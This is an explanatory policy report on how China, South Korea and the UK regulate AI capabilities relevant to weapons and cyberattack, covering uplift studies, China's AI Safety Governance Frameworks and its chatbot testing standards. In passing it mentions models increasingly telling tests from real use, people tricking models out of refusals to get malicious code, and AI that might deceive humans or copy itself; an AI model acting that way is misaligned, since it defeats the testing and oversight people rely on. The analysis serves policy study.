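# How China, South Korea and the UK Govern AI Capability for Weapons and Cyberattack

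## Why weapons and cyber capability fall outside lists of AI uses

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) are use-based, meaning that their duties depend on what people use an AI system for rather than what it can do. A company that uses an AI system to screen job applicants or help doctors choose a treatment has to meet extra requirements, while a company that uses the same system to write advertising copy does not. General-purpose models, which China, South Korea and the United Kingdom all have to deal with, fit such rules badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. These tasks include steps in making a weapon or breaking into a computer network.

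OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for example, is a general assistant that carries out tasks on a computer. An office might buy it to draft reports and fill in spreadsheets. OpenAI classed it as "High capability", the label in the company's safety policy for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and switched on extra safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI had no definitive evidence of the danger and acted as a precaution. Several developers took similar precautions in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models would help a novice develop a biological or chemical weapon. Such help is fairly mundane, such as explaining a procedure or working out why a laboratory step failed. In one study, an earlier OpenAI model, o3, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

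A use-based rule takes effect when somebody puts an AI system to a listed use, so the regulator looks first at the purpose the provider declares. Suppose a provider sells an assistant for office work, such as drafting quarterly reports, and declares no other purpose. South Korea's list of high-impact uses covers critical sectors such as energy, transport and finance, and drafting a report falls in none of them.

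A regulator who looks at the user would also struggle to identify someone who wants a weapon, because that person will not declare it. He opens an ordinary account and asks about chemistry, as thousands of students do.

A duty that begins with a use also comes too late. The model acquires its knowledge of chemistry and code during training, before the provider has written a product description or a customer has typed a question. By the time the duty applies, the dangerous ability already exists, and many people may have access to it.

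Adding "weapons development" to the list would not fix this. The provider could truthfully say that it offers no such service, so the new category would cover only the customer developing weapons, who is the least likely to comply. The European Union's AI Act has both a list of high-risk uses and a separate category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". As *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) explains, an explanatory passage of the Act ties that category to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, including the lowering of barriers to weapons development. The provider's duty under this category depends on the model's capabilities, however the customer uses it.

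A use-based rule can miss the weapons potential of narrow AI systems, which do one kind of task, just as it can miss a chatbot's. Many of these narrow systems are tools with a legitimate declared use, such as drug research. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats CBRN risk as inherent to advanced general-purpose capabilities and absent from narrow systems. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a chemistry tool built to make molecules less toxic, and researchers needed only trivial changes to make it do the opposite. The report also cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards.

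### Uplift and offensive cyber capability

Much weapons-related chemistry and biology is already in libraries, so a model that only repeats a textbook adds little danger. The added danger depends on uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI system beyond what they could do with other tools, such as a search engine. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals as typical baselines. To measure uplift, researchers give some participants the model and others only the baseline, set both groups the same task, and compare the results.

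The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, compared non-experts who had an AI model with non-experts who had only the internet. Those with the model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. That ratio could mean a rise from 1 success in 100 to 5, or from 15 to 75, and a government would rightly worry more about the second. To make a weapon, a novice with a protocol would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures.

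Other evidence is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one recent study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon. Earlier studies found small effects or none, but they had few participants and tested models that are now outdated. Researchers mostly have to use harmless substitute tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, because a realistic experiment could breach national security law or the weapons treaties.

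A rule that refers only to "uplift" also leaves open whose ability must rise. A model could help experts a great deal and novices hardly at all, or the reverse. One developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its "High" level at "meaningful uplift" to someone with PhD-level training who is working on a novel CBRN threat. Its "Critical" level includes significantly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled person to produce a known CBRN threat.

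Offensive cyber capability is a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems or to carry out steps of an attack. The harmful skill is nearly the same as the useful one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The same list could be used to repair the software or to break into it, so a broad ban on the capability would take a tool away from the people who patch networks. The evidence of misuse is also firmer than for weapons. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, though up to late 2025 it had mainly made known methods faster or larger in scale.

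### Four points where a government can act

If a list of uses does not help, a government can still act on the training data, the model's size, the results of testing the model, or the person who misuses it.

Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The September 2025 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework recommends this for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). The approach is appealing for weapons because the most sensitive material is a small part of science, but researchers have not thoroughly tested many of the safeguards for biological models, including this one. It looks much weaker against cyberattack, because ordinary programming is a large part of what an attacker needs, and a developer who removed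 it from the data could not sell the model to programmers.

Size has the advantage of being countable. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). South Korea sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, with further conditions. The largest training runs probably passed that figure in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. But compute doesn't measure what a model learned. It has also become a poorer guide to ability since January 2025, because improvements have come increasingly from refinement after the main training run and from extra computation while the model answers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, defines frontier AI by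 capability and sets no compute threshold.

In pre-deployment testing, which is AISI's main line of work, an outside body directly examines a model's capabilities before the developer releases it. The World Internet Conference report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance. But tests can miss capabilities. Outside groups have reportedly drawn stronger cyber performance from some models than pre-release tests had shown, by giving the models additional software. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Even when a test finds a dangerous capability, the model will be held back only if someone has the power to do so or the developer is willing.

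Criminal law can punish someone who builds a chemical weapon or breaks into a network, whatever tools they used, but mostly after the act. As long as the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can at least watch for suspicious requests and close accounts.

Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Nobody can recall the copies, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and an attacker can work offline. A government that wants to regulate such a model by its training data, size or test results has to do so before the developer publishes the parameters. After that, it can act only against the person who misuses the model. This matters a great deal for China, where developers have released open models rapidly, as Sheehan and Singer note.

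### What the three governments have agreed

China, South Korea and the UK have all signed one international text on the subject, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which came out of a meeting the UK hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government (2023) counted 28 countries and the European Union as signatories, and New Zealand joined in October 2024.

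The declaration already separates risks of use from risks of capability. One passage covers AI in housing, employment, health and justice, and another covers the "particular safety risks" of highly capable general-purpose models. The signatories also included narrow AI with harmful capabilities, and the chemistry tool suggests they were right to. They were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", but did not mention chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. They promised to cooperate and to build policies "across our countries", while accepting that national approaches may differ. The declaration creates no duty for any developer.

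China did not join the statements that followed. On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group that included South Korea and the UK issued a statement on testing (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023). Both countries also joined the leaders' declaration at the next summit, which they co-chaired in May 2024 (AI Seoul Summit, 2024).

The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is the text from that summit that names weapons. It lists 27 countries, including South Korea and the UK but not China, together with the European Union. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. This is close to a definition of uplift, though it leaves out help to states. The ministers also planned to identify thresholds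 at which such risks become severe, and to have proposals ready before the next summit in France. The statement does not mention nuclear weapons, radiological weapons or cyberattack.

Sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK and South Korean governments announced, and more had joined by February 2025. The UK government's list of the first sixteen includes Zhipu.ai from China and Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the companies by home country and has none under the UK, although Google signed together with its London-based laboratory, Google DeepMind.

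The signatories promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is a stronger promise than any government made at either summit, but it is voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". The text names no chemical, biological or cyberattack risk. It mentions cybersecurity only as something the companies should invest in to stop others from stealing their unreleased models.

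The Seoul Ministerial Statement mentions weapons, but the Bletchley Declaration and the company commitments do not. China did not join the Seoul statement. The closest reference to cyberattack in any of the three is the single word "cybersecurity" in the Bletchley Declaration. None of them is legally binding.

The three governments took different approaches at home. China published guidance through two bodies under its internet regulator. South Korea passed a statute, and shortly before it took effect, The Korea Herald reported that the government had promised companies at least a year without investigations or penalties. The UK set up AISI within its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has passed no law on frontier AI.

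| Country | Main instrument | Date | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024; second version September 2025 | No, though separate binding rules apply to public generative AI services |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026 | Yes, with fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,300) after the grace period |
| United Kingdom | Testing by AISI | Institute established 2023; present name since February 2025 | No |

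## How China's Safety Governance Framework describes weapons and cyber misuse

The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework describes how AI could help someone make a weapon or attack a network. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes technical standards, released the first version (Framework 1.0) on 9 September 2024 and the second (Framework 2.0) on 15 September 2025. TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which Sheehan and Singer describe as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI.

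The national computer emergency centre, also under the CAC, organised the drafting of Framework 2.0, according to the official notice in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Research institutes, universities and companies took part. The acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei, so some of the developers that the guidance addresses helped to write it.

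Neither version of the Framework is binding. In a law firm's note, *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, Mark (2024) called Framework 1.0 "non-binding yet helpful guidance", and Sheehan and Singer make the same point about Framework 2.0. Developers face no penalty for ignoring the Framework unless a binding regulation or standard repeats the demand. The text is still worth reading closely because it records what Chinese officials and their experts fear from these models and what they would like developers to do about it.

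### The clauses of Framework 1.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks, followed by technical measures against them, tasks for government and society, and advice for developers, providers and users. A table at the end pairs the risks with the measures. Half of the risks are "inherent", meaning that they come from the model, its data or the system around it. The other half, including those involving weapons and cyberattack, come from "applications".

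Clause 3.2.1(d) is about the abuse of AI for cyberattacks. It covers writing malicious code, cracking passwords, scanning networks, phishing, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. TC260 worries that AI automates attacks or makes them more efficient, so that attackers need less skill and defenders have a harder job.

Clause 3.2.2(c) covers dual-use items and technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. In it, TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the abilities a non-expert needs to obtain, make or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This is uplift, though the clause does not use the term. The clause is broader than the Seoul Ministerial Statement because it adds nuclear weapons and missiles. It also includes "cyber weapons" that automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities across many targets. It does not mention radiological weapons or help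 to people who are already experts.

Against these risks the committee proposed four measures that could matter.

**Leaving weapons data out of training.** Under clause 4.1.2(c), developers should select training data strictly to exclude "sensitive data in high-risk fields" such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. TC260 didn't define "sensitive". The term clearly covers a classified warhead design, but it's much less clear whether it covers a published paper on a toxic compound.

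**Removing features.** Under clause 4.2.2(a), providers should limit a service to what the user needs, "cut AI systems' features that might be abused", and offer nothing beyond a preset scope. This is sensible advice for a single-purpose tool. A bank can block toxicology questions in its customer-service assistant, which has no reason to answer them. But a general assistant's scope is roughly whatever its customers might ask, so its provider has little to cut. Programmers pay for features that might also help an attacker, such as reading code and spotting errors in it.

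Clause 4.2.2(b) calls for a better ability to trace the end use of AI systems, in order to prevent uses such as the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction. Export control takes a similar approach when it has sellers of machine tools ask what buyers will make with them. End use is harder to trace with a chatbot, because an inspector can visit the address where a machine tool was delivered, while a chatbot provider sees only an account and its questions, not what the user does in a laboratory.

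**Registering powerful systems.** In clause 5.1, TC260 proposed that the authorities register systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold" and systems used in specific industries and sectors. Both kinds of system would have to be able to protect safety at every stage, from design to maintenance.

The registration proposal is the most relevant of the four to general-purpose models, because it is the only part of Framework 1.0 that would impose a duty based on how powerful a system is. An office assistant with no listed use could fall under it. But TC260 set no numerical threshold, and it did not explain how to measure reasoning capacity or whether "computing" capacity means the operations used to train the model or the hardware that runs it. South Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP has many faults, but developers can at least work out whether a model exceeds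 it. TC260 also did not propose checking registered systems for weapons or cyber capability.

The framework also gives developers little advice on what to do after somebody finds a dangerous capability. It says developers should test regularly, write detailed reports on the problems they find and propose improvements. They should also be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version. Providers should report incidents and vulnerabilities to the authorities, and should keep a contractual right to cut off a customer who misuses the service. The framework's closest guidance on release decisions is that developers should judge a product's readiness by the legal and risk requirements of its target market. TC260 set no level of weapons or cyber capability at which a developer should hold a model back.

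### Remedies that do not fit the risks

TC260 described uplift well, as a model increasing what a non-expert can do. But it then classified uplift as an application risk and looked for a remedy in how models are applied. Tracing end use is also a use-based measure, and it comes too late for the same reason a list of uses does.

The framework's measures fit the risk of cyberattack less well than the risk of weapons misuse. Section 4.2.1, which is meant to address cyberspace risks, contains two measures: a mechanism to stop people from interfering or tampering with a model while it runs, and a safeguard on the output of sensitive personal information and important data. These protect an AI system or the people whose data it handles, but they don't address someone using a properly working model to attack others.

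One might suspect that this is an accident of the headings, and that TC260 meant other measures to apply as well. Its own table suggests otherwise:

| Risk in Framework 1.0 | Technical measures in the same row | What those measures do |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse for cyberattacks, 3.2.1(d) | 4.2.1(a) | Protect the model from interference and tampering |
| Misuse of dual-use items and technologies, 3.2.2(c) | 4.2.2(a) and (b) | Cut features open to abuse; trace end use |
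| Improper content and poisoning in training data, 3.1.2(b) | 4.1.2(b) to (f) | Clean up training data, including the exclusion of weapons data; control exports of models |
| Data leakage, 3.1.2(d) | 4.1.2(c) and (d) | Exclude weapons data; protect personal and important data |

The only technical measure in the cyberattack row is clause 4.2.1(a), the one against tampering. On the most generous reading, "interference" includes tricking a model into dropping its refusals, a common way to get malicious code out of it, and the clause would then make some attacks harder. But the clause's stated aim is reliable output, and it would not affect an attacker who asks an innocent-looking question and gets a correct answer.

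The last two rows are odder. TC260 paired the exclusion of weapons data with training-data poisoning and leaks, but not with the weapons risk, even though it is the only measure that would change what a model knows about weapons. Apparently the committee was thinking of weapons data as secrets that a model might reveal in an answer, like a company's customer list. That worry is reasonable, but it differs from the worry that a novice could learn chemistry from a model that holds no secrets.

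However, some of the mismatches in the table are probably careless drafting, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a carefully worked-out position. In another row, TC260's only answer to the risk that faulty AI causes accidents in traffic, finance or medicine is clause 4.2.2(b), which is about tracing the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction and does not address such accidents.

Framework 1.0 also addresses cyberattack indirectly in two ways. First, the dual-use clause mentions "cyber weapons", so a developer could apply its advice on cutting features to them. Second, the table's column of wider governance measures gives a single list for all application risks, including cyberattack, fake news and discrimination: tiered management (which includes the registration proposal), traceable services, training of specialists, public education and supervision, and international cooperation.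 The table pairs the measure that sounds most useful against attackers, sharing threat information and preparing an emergency response, with flaws in AI systems themselves rather than with application risks.

### What Framework 2.0 changed

A year later the drafters came much closer to treating weapons as a problem of what a model knows. According to Jiang's China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025), they wrote in the preface that advances in AI had been "beyond expectation". They were referring to models with much stronger reasoning and to small, efficient open models that had made AI far easier to deploy.

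Framework 2.0 lists a separate risk that Sheehan and Singer quote as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". This risk begins with knowledge already inside the system, rather than with a person's misuse, as in Framework 1.0. Jiang reports the drafters' explanation that developers often train models on broad datasets, which may include basic knowledge related to these weapons. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the most detailed acknowledgement by the Chinese government that modern AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an explainer on the document, counted its treatment of such extreme risks among the most important updates.

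The document keeps part of the old classification. Jiang places the new risk among its "real-world threats", and "real-world risks" was one of the application headings in Framework 1.0.

The Safety Governance Framework also warns about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents or the web and adds what it finds to the user's question before the model answers. It says that through such tools, "extremist groups and terrorists may be able to acquire relevant knowledge". The warning is sound because a model with a search tool can summarise and explain a document that was not in its training data, so its dangerous abilities depend partly on what the provider connects it to.

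Framework 2.0 contains the Chinese government's first authoritative discussion of open-weight models, according to Sheehan and Singer. It warns that flaws in a base model could spread to every product built on it, and that open models could make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Framework 1.0 already had a clause on security flaws that pass from one model to the next. The warning about malicious models is new, and it is the one relevant to weapons and cyberattack.

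The drafters proposed to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models, a remedy that Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. It covers inherited flaws but not deliberate misuse, such as a criminal retraining an open model to write malware. A useful remedy would have to address what developers release, but Chinese policy encourages open release. In clause 5.5 of Framework 1.0, TC260 urged that AI technologies be made available to the public on open-source terms, as a way to secure the supply chain.

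Framework 2.0 is more practical than its predecessor in other ways too. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 pieces of safety advice, arranged by stage from development to use. Developers should be able to roll back to an earlier version, those who deploy a system should check outside tools for vulnerabilities, and operators should keep logs. Logs would provide some data for tracing end use, at least when a model runs on the provider's servers. The framework also calls for an "AI safety assessment system". Sheehan and Singer single this out as notable, but add that China lags behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

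### Can developers keep weapons knowledge out?

Framework 2.0 repeats the advice to exclude sensitive weapons data from training, which Sheehan and Singer present as one of the countermeasures to the new weapons risk. If they are right, the advice has moved to where it belongs, with the risk it addresses. But Framework 2.0 also acknowledges that ordinary training data contains basic weapons knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with that advice.

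They can both be right if "sensitive" data and "basic" knowledge are different things. If a developer deleted every document it could find on producing a particular nerve agent but kept the university chemistry, the resulting model would be less helpful for making that agent. It could still explain how to plan a reaction, purify a product and work out why a step had failed. Deleting that knowledge too would ruin the model for students and drug companies.

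Retrieval weakens the measure further, because a search tool can fetch the missing documents if they are in a journal or on a website, or the user can paste them in. If the model is open-weight, someone who has the documents can train it on them. A model that reasons better may also be able to infer more of the missing information from the training data that remains.

Exclusion is still useful, largely because it works before release. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, but he has to find and add missing knowledge himself, and the people governments worry about most when they discuss uplift are the least able to do that. Chinese developers publish many of their models, which makes exclusion more valuable than the alternatives in clause 4.2.2, because a provider cannot limit the features of a copy on someone else's computer or trace its end use.

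Excluding sensitive material from training data can probably make the last and most specialised steps toward a weapon harder, as long as the material is rare, but it can't keep knowledge of chemistry out of a capable general model. Neither version of the Framework is known to propose anything comparable for cyberattack, since the fields TC260 named in clause 4.1.2(c) are all weapons fields.

### The grading scheme

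Framework 1.0 raised the idea of grading AI systems but gave no method. According to Sheehan and Singer, Framework 2.0 grades risk by three factors: the level of intelligence, the nature of the application and the scale of application. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists five grades: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt the scheme to their own field.

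Of the three factors, only "level of intelligence" does not depend on how a model is used. It gives regulators a reason to examine a powerful general assistant even if its declared purpose is drafting reports. Scale is another reason, since a model with a hundred million users is more likely to have a dangerous user among them. A popular frontier chatbot should score high on both factors.

By contrast, the chemistry tool that researchers repurposed to generate toxic molecules would rate as low or moderate risk on all three factors. It does one thing, so its level of intelligence is presumably low. Its declared application is drug research, and perhaps a few dozen laboratories use it. Yet a government worried about chemical weapons should look at this sort of system, because a narrow system's general intelligence is a poor indicator of its dangerous knowledge.

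Sector regulators may also overlook weapons misuse if they are left to work out the details. A transport regulator can say which driving systems are risky, and a financial regulator can do the same for lending. But the risk that an AI product helps someone make a chemical weapon isn't specific to the sector where it is sold, so a regulator adapting the scheme to its own industry has no particular reason to ask about it.

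Sheehan and Singer report that ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. According to SESEC, the standard's title refers to "Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application", which suggests that it will grade applications.

### Diplomacy or a plan for domestic standards

How seriously to take any of this depends on the Framework's main audience. If it is foreign, the passages on terrorists and nuclear weapons may chiefly be meant to show that China is a responsible power, but if it is domestic, they are a hint of future rules.

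There is good evidence that the framework serves a diplomatic purpose. TC260 wrote Framework 1.0 to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping had launched in October 2023, and it published official English translations of both versions. Framework 1.0 includes a call for an international AI institution within the United Nations and a plan to study a "governance alliance" that would give developing countries more say. Chinese state media have also presented the second version as serving an international purpose. Lin (2025) is headlined *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, and Jiang quoted Hong on matching international practice and offering a "China solution".

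Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the document is mainly domestic. They note that the CAC released it during a national cybersecurity week, rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China promoted a different initiative. Their better argument is that in January 2025, four months after Framework 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it, and completed some of them within the year. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

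Geopolitechs differs slightly, saying the Framework has moved from a domestic focus to an international presence. But it also describes the yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence at home without issuing new binding laws, and it expects a new international organisation, WAIO, to represent China abroad. Its account therefore seems closer to the domestic reading than it first appears.

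The domestic reading is more convincing, but it doesn't necessarily apply to weapons. The standards that Sheehan and Singer report as finished cover the labelling of AI-generated content, which doesn't stop a model from teaching someone the chemistry needed for a weapon. They also point out that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far.

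Up to early 2026, China's work on severe AI risks consisted mostly of plans. *AI Safety in China #17*, published by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows Chinese work on AI safety, credited Framework 1.0 with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". *AI Safety in China #19* found that plans for technical standards a few months later also covered frontier risks. A week after Framework 2.0 appeared, however, TC260 issued guidelines on responding to AI security incidents that *AI Safety in China #23* noted do not explicitly address frontier risks. In early 2026, Concordia AI was still waiting to see whether an updated list of standards would come out, which *AI Safety in China #26* called a key indicator. The frameworks may still be a real sign of standards to come, but a developer could reasonably have ignored that sign in the meantime.

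### The third version

TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of that year's cybersecurity week. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice on the state news agency's website, says the framework keeps the earlier approach of classifying risks, addressing them with technical measures and adding wider governance. The notice uses the language of guidance, describing the framework's purpose as building consensus and improving the ability to prevent risk.

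Cyberattack has become much more prominent in the framework. In 2024 it was one clause among 26. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists it first among the new risks in its preface, which says that AI has sharply increased how automated, large-scale and intelligent attacks can be, and that this is reshaping the balance between attack and defence. The preface also raises the concern that models are beginning to improve themselves at an accelerating pace.

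The new version has an appendix on the risks of agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean opinion piece, likens its demands to personnel management: each agent should have its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, a human should approve high-risk operations, and the operator should withdraw the agent's credentials when the agent is taken out of service. The piece argues that China now regulates what AI does, while South Korea is still defining where people use it. The argument has some merit, because an agent that needs permission before a risky operation is less likely to break into a network by mistake or on its own initiative, whatever sector it works in. However, these controls depend on the operator's willingness to apply them, and a criminal running his own agent will give it every permission it can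 use.

Version 3.0 of the framework also covers checking in more detail. A researcher at a state institute that helped draft it told the state media outlet 央广网 that it combines companies' own assessments, third-party verification, and reviews and spot checks by regulators (*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). In the same report, an official from the CAC's data and technology centre said that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of how well models' safety guardrails hold.

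China has also made more diplomatic use of the Framework. The day after the release, shortly before Xi was due to meet President Trump in Washington, a Foreign Ministry spokesman cited Framework 3.0 when reporters asked him about warnings from American AI researchers. He called for the United Nations to take the main role in governing AI (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026)). The Framework can serve both diplomacy and standards-setting, but Chinese developers still have to look elsewhere for their legal obligations.

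## Which Chinese rules bind developers

For a Chinese company opening a general chatbot to the public, the main legal duties come from the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The CAC and six other central regulators, including the planning commission, issued them on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). They took effect that August. The measures are still titled "interim" three years later, but unlike the Framework, they bind companies and carry penalties.

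The regulators were mostly concerned with what a service produces. Article 4 forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, advocates terrorism, or promotes ethnic hatred, obscenity or false information. Providers must also prevent discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property. None of the 24 articles mentions weapons or malicious code. A working recipe for a nerve agent probably counts as content that endangers national security, but the provider would have to decide that for itself.

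### From a finished model to a public service

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures don't define the phrase, but a chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people clearly fits. The filing requirement therefore depends on a service's political influence, not on its model's skill in chemistry.

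In 2024, TC260's technical document *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024) set out the content of the assessment. The company had to give a separate result, with evidence, for every provision in Chapters 5 to 8, which cover training data, the model, safety measures and the test questions. If it did the assessment in-house, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment and for its legal part had to sign the report. The company then submitted the report with its filing.

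The company does most of the checking itself, though it may hire an outside assessor. It writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions that might draw out bad answers and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be free of the risks on TC260's list. Under TC260-003, the company had to do this three times, using human reviewers, keywords and a classification model.

Two further sets of questions test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 questions that it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of another 300 questions, on subjects such as Chinese history, gender and health, that it ought to answer. The second requirement stops a developer from passing with a chatbot that refuses every sensitive question.

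The regulator receives the report, and TC260 offered TC260-003 to officials as a reference for judging services. Inspectors can also require a provider to explain its training data and algorithms and to give them technical help. But the Interim Measures don't set out how officials review a filing, how long they may take or on what grounds they may refuse one. TC260-003 let a company report that it met the requirements only in part if it gave reasons, and TC260 did not specify whether such a filing should fail. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes Chinese AI companies as working under "a licencing regime", which implies that officials can refuse a filing, although the word "filing" suggests that a company only notifies the government.

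If the authorities say no, the company has not completed a step that Article 17 requires, and opening the chatbot anyway would breach the Interim Measures. The penalties come from other statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law. Where those set no penalty, the authorities can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses to do so, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The police and courts deal with anything that is also a public security offence or a crime.

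These powers can keep a chatbot off the market, but they apply to the service rather than the model behind it. The Interim Measures do not mention ordering a developer to delete a model, protect its parameters from theft or stop its own staff from using it. If an official somehow learned from a filing that a model could design a nerve agent, he could try to keep it from the public, but the Interim Measures contain no procedure for dealing with the model itself.

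After launch, Article 14 requires a provider that discovers users doing something illegal to warn them, limit their functions or cut them off, and also to keep records and report to the authorities. This duty could apply to someone who is plainly asking for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. But it depends on what the provider notices, and TC260's advice on what to look for mostly concerned political content.

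### What the tests look for

An appendix to TC260-003 lists 31 risks, and the company's test questions have to cover all of them:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism, obscenity, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets |
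| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or automatic control |

Neither weapons-making nor attack code is among the risks TC260 lists. A conscientious developer could put questions about nerve agents under "endangering national security", "other content prohibited by laws" or danger to another person's health. A request for a bomb that also praises terrorists would fit under the promotion of terrorism. But TC260 asked for only 50 questions on each risk in the first two groups and 20 on each of the others, and it let developers write the questions themselves. A developer could therefore meet the requirement for national security with 50 questions about leaked military maps.

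TC260-003 mentions weapons and malware in a general clause near the beginning, in Chapter 4. There, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be careful with AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on security risks such as cases where generative AI "may be used to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons". TC260 thus listed malware and weapons as security risks, although people sometimes cite the clause as a warning about long-term dangers. The clause does not mention nuclear or radiological weapons.

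The sentence had almost no effect on filing, because the assessment covered only Chapters 5 to 8. The company didn't have to report a result for Chapter 4, attach evidence or write questions about it. It could truthfully report that it fully met the requirements without ever asking its model about chemical weapons.

The successor to TC260-003, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 (*Cybersecurity Technology*), omits even that sentence. China's market regulator (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration issued the standard on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. Its list still has 31 risks, and the standard doesn't mention malware, biological weapons or chemical weapons.

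The drafters gave no reason for the change. The contents page of the Chinese original, SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), goes straight from definitions to training data, so the chapter of general provisions is gone. Most likely the sentence was dropped with its chapter because a general call for caution seemed out of place among measurable requirements. Less than five months later, Framework 2.0 treated weapons knowledge inside models as a separate risk, so China's advice on weapons became more specific soon after the filing standard stopped mentioning them.

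SAMR also changed the label on the list of risks from "normative" to "for reference". The change is smaller than it looks, because the main text still sets the 90% pass mark and a note still defines that mark by the same 31 risks.

Even if weapons were added to the list, this would not be a good test for them. Suppose a developer included 20 weapons questions in its bank of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten. If the model answered all ten in full and everything else harmlessly, it would score 99% and pass easily. A 90% pass mark may be reasonable for rude or biased answers, where the harm comes from volume, but one correct synthesis route may be all someone needs to make a weapon.

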